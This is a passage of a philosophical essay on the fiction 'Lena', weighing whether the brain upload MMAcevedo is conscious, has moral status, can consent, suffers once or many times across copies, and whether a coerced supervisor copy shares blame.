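The second claim, which concerns moral status, is the easiest to defend. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) defines a being with moral status as one that matters for its own sake. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) quotes the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who says of such a being that "we may not treat it in just any way we please". It also reports that most people who write about the question think the capacity to feel pain is enough for moral status. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so if an upload's pain feels the same as ours, it is hard to see why it would matter that the upload runs on silicon.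 *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes Bostrom as writing in 2001 that "Substrate is morally irrelevant".

Bostrom and Shulman mention a possible exception based on Warren's view that relationships can raise a being's moral status, and that this is why babies and pets count for more than their mental abilities alone would justify. No one has that kind of relationship with the four-millionth instance of MMAcevedo. But on Warren's view relationships only add to moral status, and an adult human mind already has enough without them.

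The third claim depends on what the operators are doing. An owner could say that he wants only the work, and that boredom and exhaustion are regrettable side effects. He couldn't say this about red motivation if red means pain, because it would then work only by hurting the workers. Even without red motivation, an owner who knows that his workers will be miserable and starts another million anyway has a poor defence, even if he would have preferred them happy.

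### Would an upload feel anything?

The philosopher John Searle would have rejected the first claim. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The man's answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics asked what would happen if the rules copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is roughly what an upload does. Searle replied that the man could follow such rules by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle thought a computer model of a brain would no more be conscious than a model of a storm would get someone wet. In his view, brains produce minds through biological powers that a copy of the firing pattern lacks.

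Scott Aaronson complains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Searle loudly asserts these powers without explaining them. The storm comparison is also weaker than it seems. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, and the two sides disagree about whether pain is more like rain or addition.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more definite reason for doubt. It measures consciousness by how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A brain scores high because it is full of feedback, while an ordinary processor scores very low whatever program it runs, because each of its components affects only a few others at any moment. On this theory, MMAcevedo could beg an operator to stop while feeling almost nothing. The same program might feel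 a great deal on a chip with the physical wiring of a brain, so the morality of the industry would depend on the hardware it used.

Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory for that kind of reason. They think an account of consciousness should help explain why we have the concept and why we talk about it. Under integrated information theory, a system can have any amount of consciousness, regardless of what it can think, notice or report.

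The best-known argument on the other side comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time, until none are left, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour therefore never changes, including what you say about how you feel. If the final silicon brain isn't conscious, your consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended a full inner life. If it faded, then at some stage you felt only a faint trace of a toothache while sincerely insisting that it was agony, with nothing wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers finds both unlikely and concludes that the silicon brain is conscious.

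Brian Tomasik disagrees sharply with Chalmers about what consciousness is, but he writes in Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about* that the example works equally well for reductionists like him. Searle wasn't persuaded by this kind of case. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he had described a patient who goes blind as the chips go in, while hearing his own voice announce that he can see. A defender of integrated information theory can accept that outcome too. So the argument shows that both views have to accept something strange, but it doesn't refute either of them.

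MMAcevedo was also made differently, by scanning Acevedo's brain and loading the result into a computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes this from gradual replacement. To get from gradual replacement to a scanned upload, we have to assume that a program running on a shared processor supports consciousness as well as a network of separate chips does. That seems plausible, but integrated information theory denies it.

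Most experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought conscious computer systems are possible in principle. They named brain emulation as one way to make them and offered little evidence against the idea. The physicist Adrian Kent is more cautious, and points out in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that even an emulation that behaves perfectly might not be conscious, because we have no firm facts about consciousness to go on.

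Anders Sandberg, who works on the ethics and feasibility of brain emulation, addresses this uncertainty in "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014). He proposes assuming that any emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain, and treating it accordingly. He was thinking largely of animal research, where a scientist would give an emulated mouse simulated painkillers. If the mouse feels nothing, this wastes a little effort, which is much better than torturing a mouse by mistake.

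The rule would be far more expensive for qntm's industry, which would have to give up most of its business. But someone who gives MMAcevedo only a 1 per cent chance of being conscious should still expect, on average, 1.5 billion years of human experience from the 152 billion in "Lena". A commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that slave owners had found plenty of reasons to regard slaves as less than people, and predicted that people would avoid thinking about uploads even more easily, by saying that a program only copies the appearance of suffering. The doubt could still be correct, but this is a good reason to be suspicious when an operator raises it.

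### Lies and consent

Suppose an operator starts MMAcevedo, tells him it is 2033, gives him a week of interesting analysis to do, and deletes him before he gets tired. He is cheerful throughout. Most people would probably still feel that something is wrong with this, even though it can't be pain.

One candidate is the lie. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the victim of a false promise can't possibly agree to how the liar is treating him, because the trick works only while he doesn't know about it. The same is true of the invented year. The operator needs to lie only if the instance wouldn't willingly do the job after hearing the truth, and in that case the operator is getting around a refusal.

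Making an instance work without its consent is a separate wrong from deceiving it. An operator could do so without lying, either by telling the instance everything and then forcing it to work, or by never asking. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it, and an emulated neurology graduate clearly can.

The operator might answer that Acevedo did consent, in 2031, and that each instance is Acevedo. This argument is stronger than it first seems, because the instance remembers volunteering. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's view, which Kent discusses, you are connected to your past self mostly by continuity of memory and character. An instance has that connection to the man who agreed to the scan, and people are bound by agreements their past selves signed.

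Acevedo agreed to research, but he can't have given informed consent to working in an upload industry that he had no idea would exist. Nor does agreeing to take part in an experiment oblige anyone to stay in it. Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, a human subject must be free to end the experiment. The first instance asked the researchers to stop and they did, which suggests that they understood this. If an instance is Acevedo, it has his right to change his mind, and if it is somebody else, it never agreed to anything, so the operator can't rely on his consent in either case.

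Even a signed contract to be a slave would not justify forcing Acevedo to work. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce such a contract, because a person who sells himself gives up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. Acevedo's later permissions provide little justification either, because they covered named laboratories, and the trade grew out of copies that people shared without asking. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, which fairly describes what happens to Acevedo in 2049.

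They don't think consent settles everything. Somebody could engineer it, or copy an unusually compliant person until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". The willing copies described in the last section might all consent and still need protection.

These two wrongs also depend less on whether uploads are conscious. The ability to feel pain is generally thought to be enough for moral status, but there may be other grounds for it. A philosopher who bases moral status on the ability to reason and make choices could think that deceiving MMAcevedo is wrong even if he feels nothing, though many people would say that a being without feelings can't be wronged.

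### Do identical copies suffer twice?

If two computers start the same image in pain and run it in exactly the same way, there are either two painful experiences or one that exists in two places. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that there are two. If there were only one, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering and there would be no objection to doing it. His main argument is that if the universe is infinite, every possible human experience probably already exists somewhere. If duplicates didn't count, nothing we did could then add to the world's suffering or reduce it, which hardly anybody believes.

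Kent shows why people still hesitate. He imagines giving an emulated woman called Alice a good life, then running the identical life many more times. It isn't obvious that a thousand runs are a thousand times as valuable as one, or as valuable as a thousand different lives. One could grant Bostrom that each run is a separate experience and still think that repeating a good life adds little. It would be harder to argue that a second Alice's pain matters less because the first Alice had already felt the same pain.

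The question doesn't come up for most of the work in the stories. Kent has to assume that his copies are sealed off from the outside world and receive the same random numbers, because otherwise their lives would diverge. But instances of MMAcevedo do different jobs for different operators. Even if a million of them share an identical first ten minutes, those minutes are only about 1/1,800 of a 300-hour working life.

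Whether identical experiences count once or once per copy matters much more for the images that wake in a panic, because they panic before anybody has given them a task. If an operator starts a million of them on the same script and each is terrified for an hour in exactly the same way, the total is either one hour of terror or about 114 years of it.

One reader raised the case of an upload running on a computer that does every calculation on three processors at once and takes the majority result, so that a fault in one does no harm. It is hard to say whether such a machine would contain one person or three. Bostrom and Shulman say that two runs contain twice as much experience if they are independent. Processors that compare only their final answers are independent until then, which suggests three experiences. If they vote after every step, each one's next state depends on the other two,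 and they look more like a single machine with backups. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that a system with unreliable parts, or with varying degrees of parallelism, can contain a fractional number of identical experiences. An engineer who added backup processors to a bank of uploads might therefore multiply the suffering in it by some number between one and three, without any of the uploads noticing.

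Speed causes a similar difficulty. Bostrom and Shulman think an hour of experience counts the same however fast the computer runs it, and the running total in "Lena" is also in subjective years. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that anyone has explained subjective duration in a way that would make it the right measure of how bad an experience is. If clock time counted instead, work done at a hundred times normal speed would be only a hundredth as bad as the same work at normal speed, which is hard to believe when the instance has experienced every hour of it.

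### The supervisor's share of the blame

The supervisor image in "Driver" is a victim for all the reasons above, but it may also hurt the other images, for instance if it manages them with red motivation.

A supervisor whose owners have disguised the job doesn't know that it is harming anyone and is hardly to blame. It is harder to judge one that understands what it is doing and obeys out of fear. Aristotle discussed such acts in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he imagined a tyrant who holds a man's family and orders him to do something shameful. He called acts like this mixed, because the man chooses to obey but would never have done so without the threat. Aristotle thought we should pardon people who give way under pressure that nobody could withstand, but that there are some things a person should die rather than do.

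Courts have had to decide where that limit lies. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier, helped shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995 and said his commanders would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal decided, by three votes to two, that such a threat can reduce a soldier's sentence for killing innocent people but can't excuse him. He eventually received a five-year sentence. One of the dissenting judges, Antonio Cassese, thought it could matter that the victims would have died whatever Erdemović did.

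By that standard, much depends on whether deleting an instance counts as killing. Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that it might not, since destroying a person is so terrible partly because there is only one of them, and a digital upload can be copied. The stored image survives, but the instance's experiences since it started are lost. The instance is lost too, unless one thinks of the deletion as Acevedo losing a couple of weeks of memory. Aaronson's suggestion doesn't justify hurting the instance before deleting it.

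The supervisor can't use Cassese's point to say, as Erdemović could, that its refusal would change nothing. Its owner can replace it in seconds, but the replacement would be a copy of it. If this instance would refuse once it understood the job, a fresh copy in the same position would very probably refuse too, and so would the next one, which would make the image useless as a supervisor. Unfortunately, the operators can keep changing what they tell the copies. They found the best lies for MMAcevedo by trial and error, and they need only one version of events that makes the supervisor comply.

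Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share responsibility, as a person today answers for what he did years ago. This works for a copy saved after the abuse, because it remembers what it did. It seems unfair to a fresh copy of the original file, which has done nothing yet, even if we can predict what it will do.

In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi called the position of prisoners with power over other prisoners the "grey zone". It included people who accepted small privileges to survive and people who enjoyed beating others, and he distinguished between them. But he thought nobody had the right to judge the prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria. He considered the creation of those squads the Nazis' most demonic crime, because it tried to shift the guilt onto the victims. On this view, using an upload as a supervisor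 to coerce other uploads wrongs the supervisor, on top of the forced labour. A supervisor that volunteered and likes the work deserves less sympathy, though its owner chose to run thousands of copies of it for that reason.

The owner remains responsible in all these cases, since he set up the arrangement and profits from it. It is harder to say who else is responsible. One reader of "Lena" asked whether a cloud company would be unknowingly taking part in slavery and torture if its servers ran an instance of MMAcevedo under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it. The company would have the same excuse as a deceived supervisor, at least until it had reason to suspect what its customers were doing.

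Bostrom and Shulman think society will need a way to look inside private computers. They propose a digital inspector with full access that would report whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memories of the visit to protect legitimate secrets. The inspector might itself be a mind with moral status, in which case their rule about informed consent would apply to its job too.
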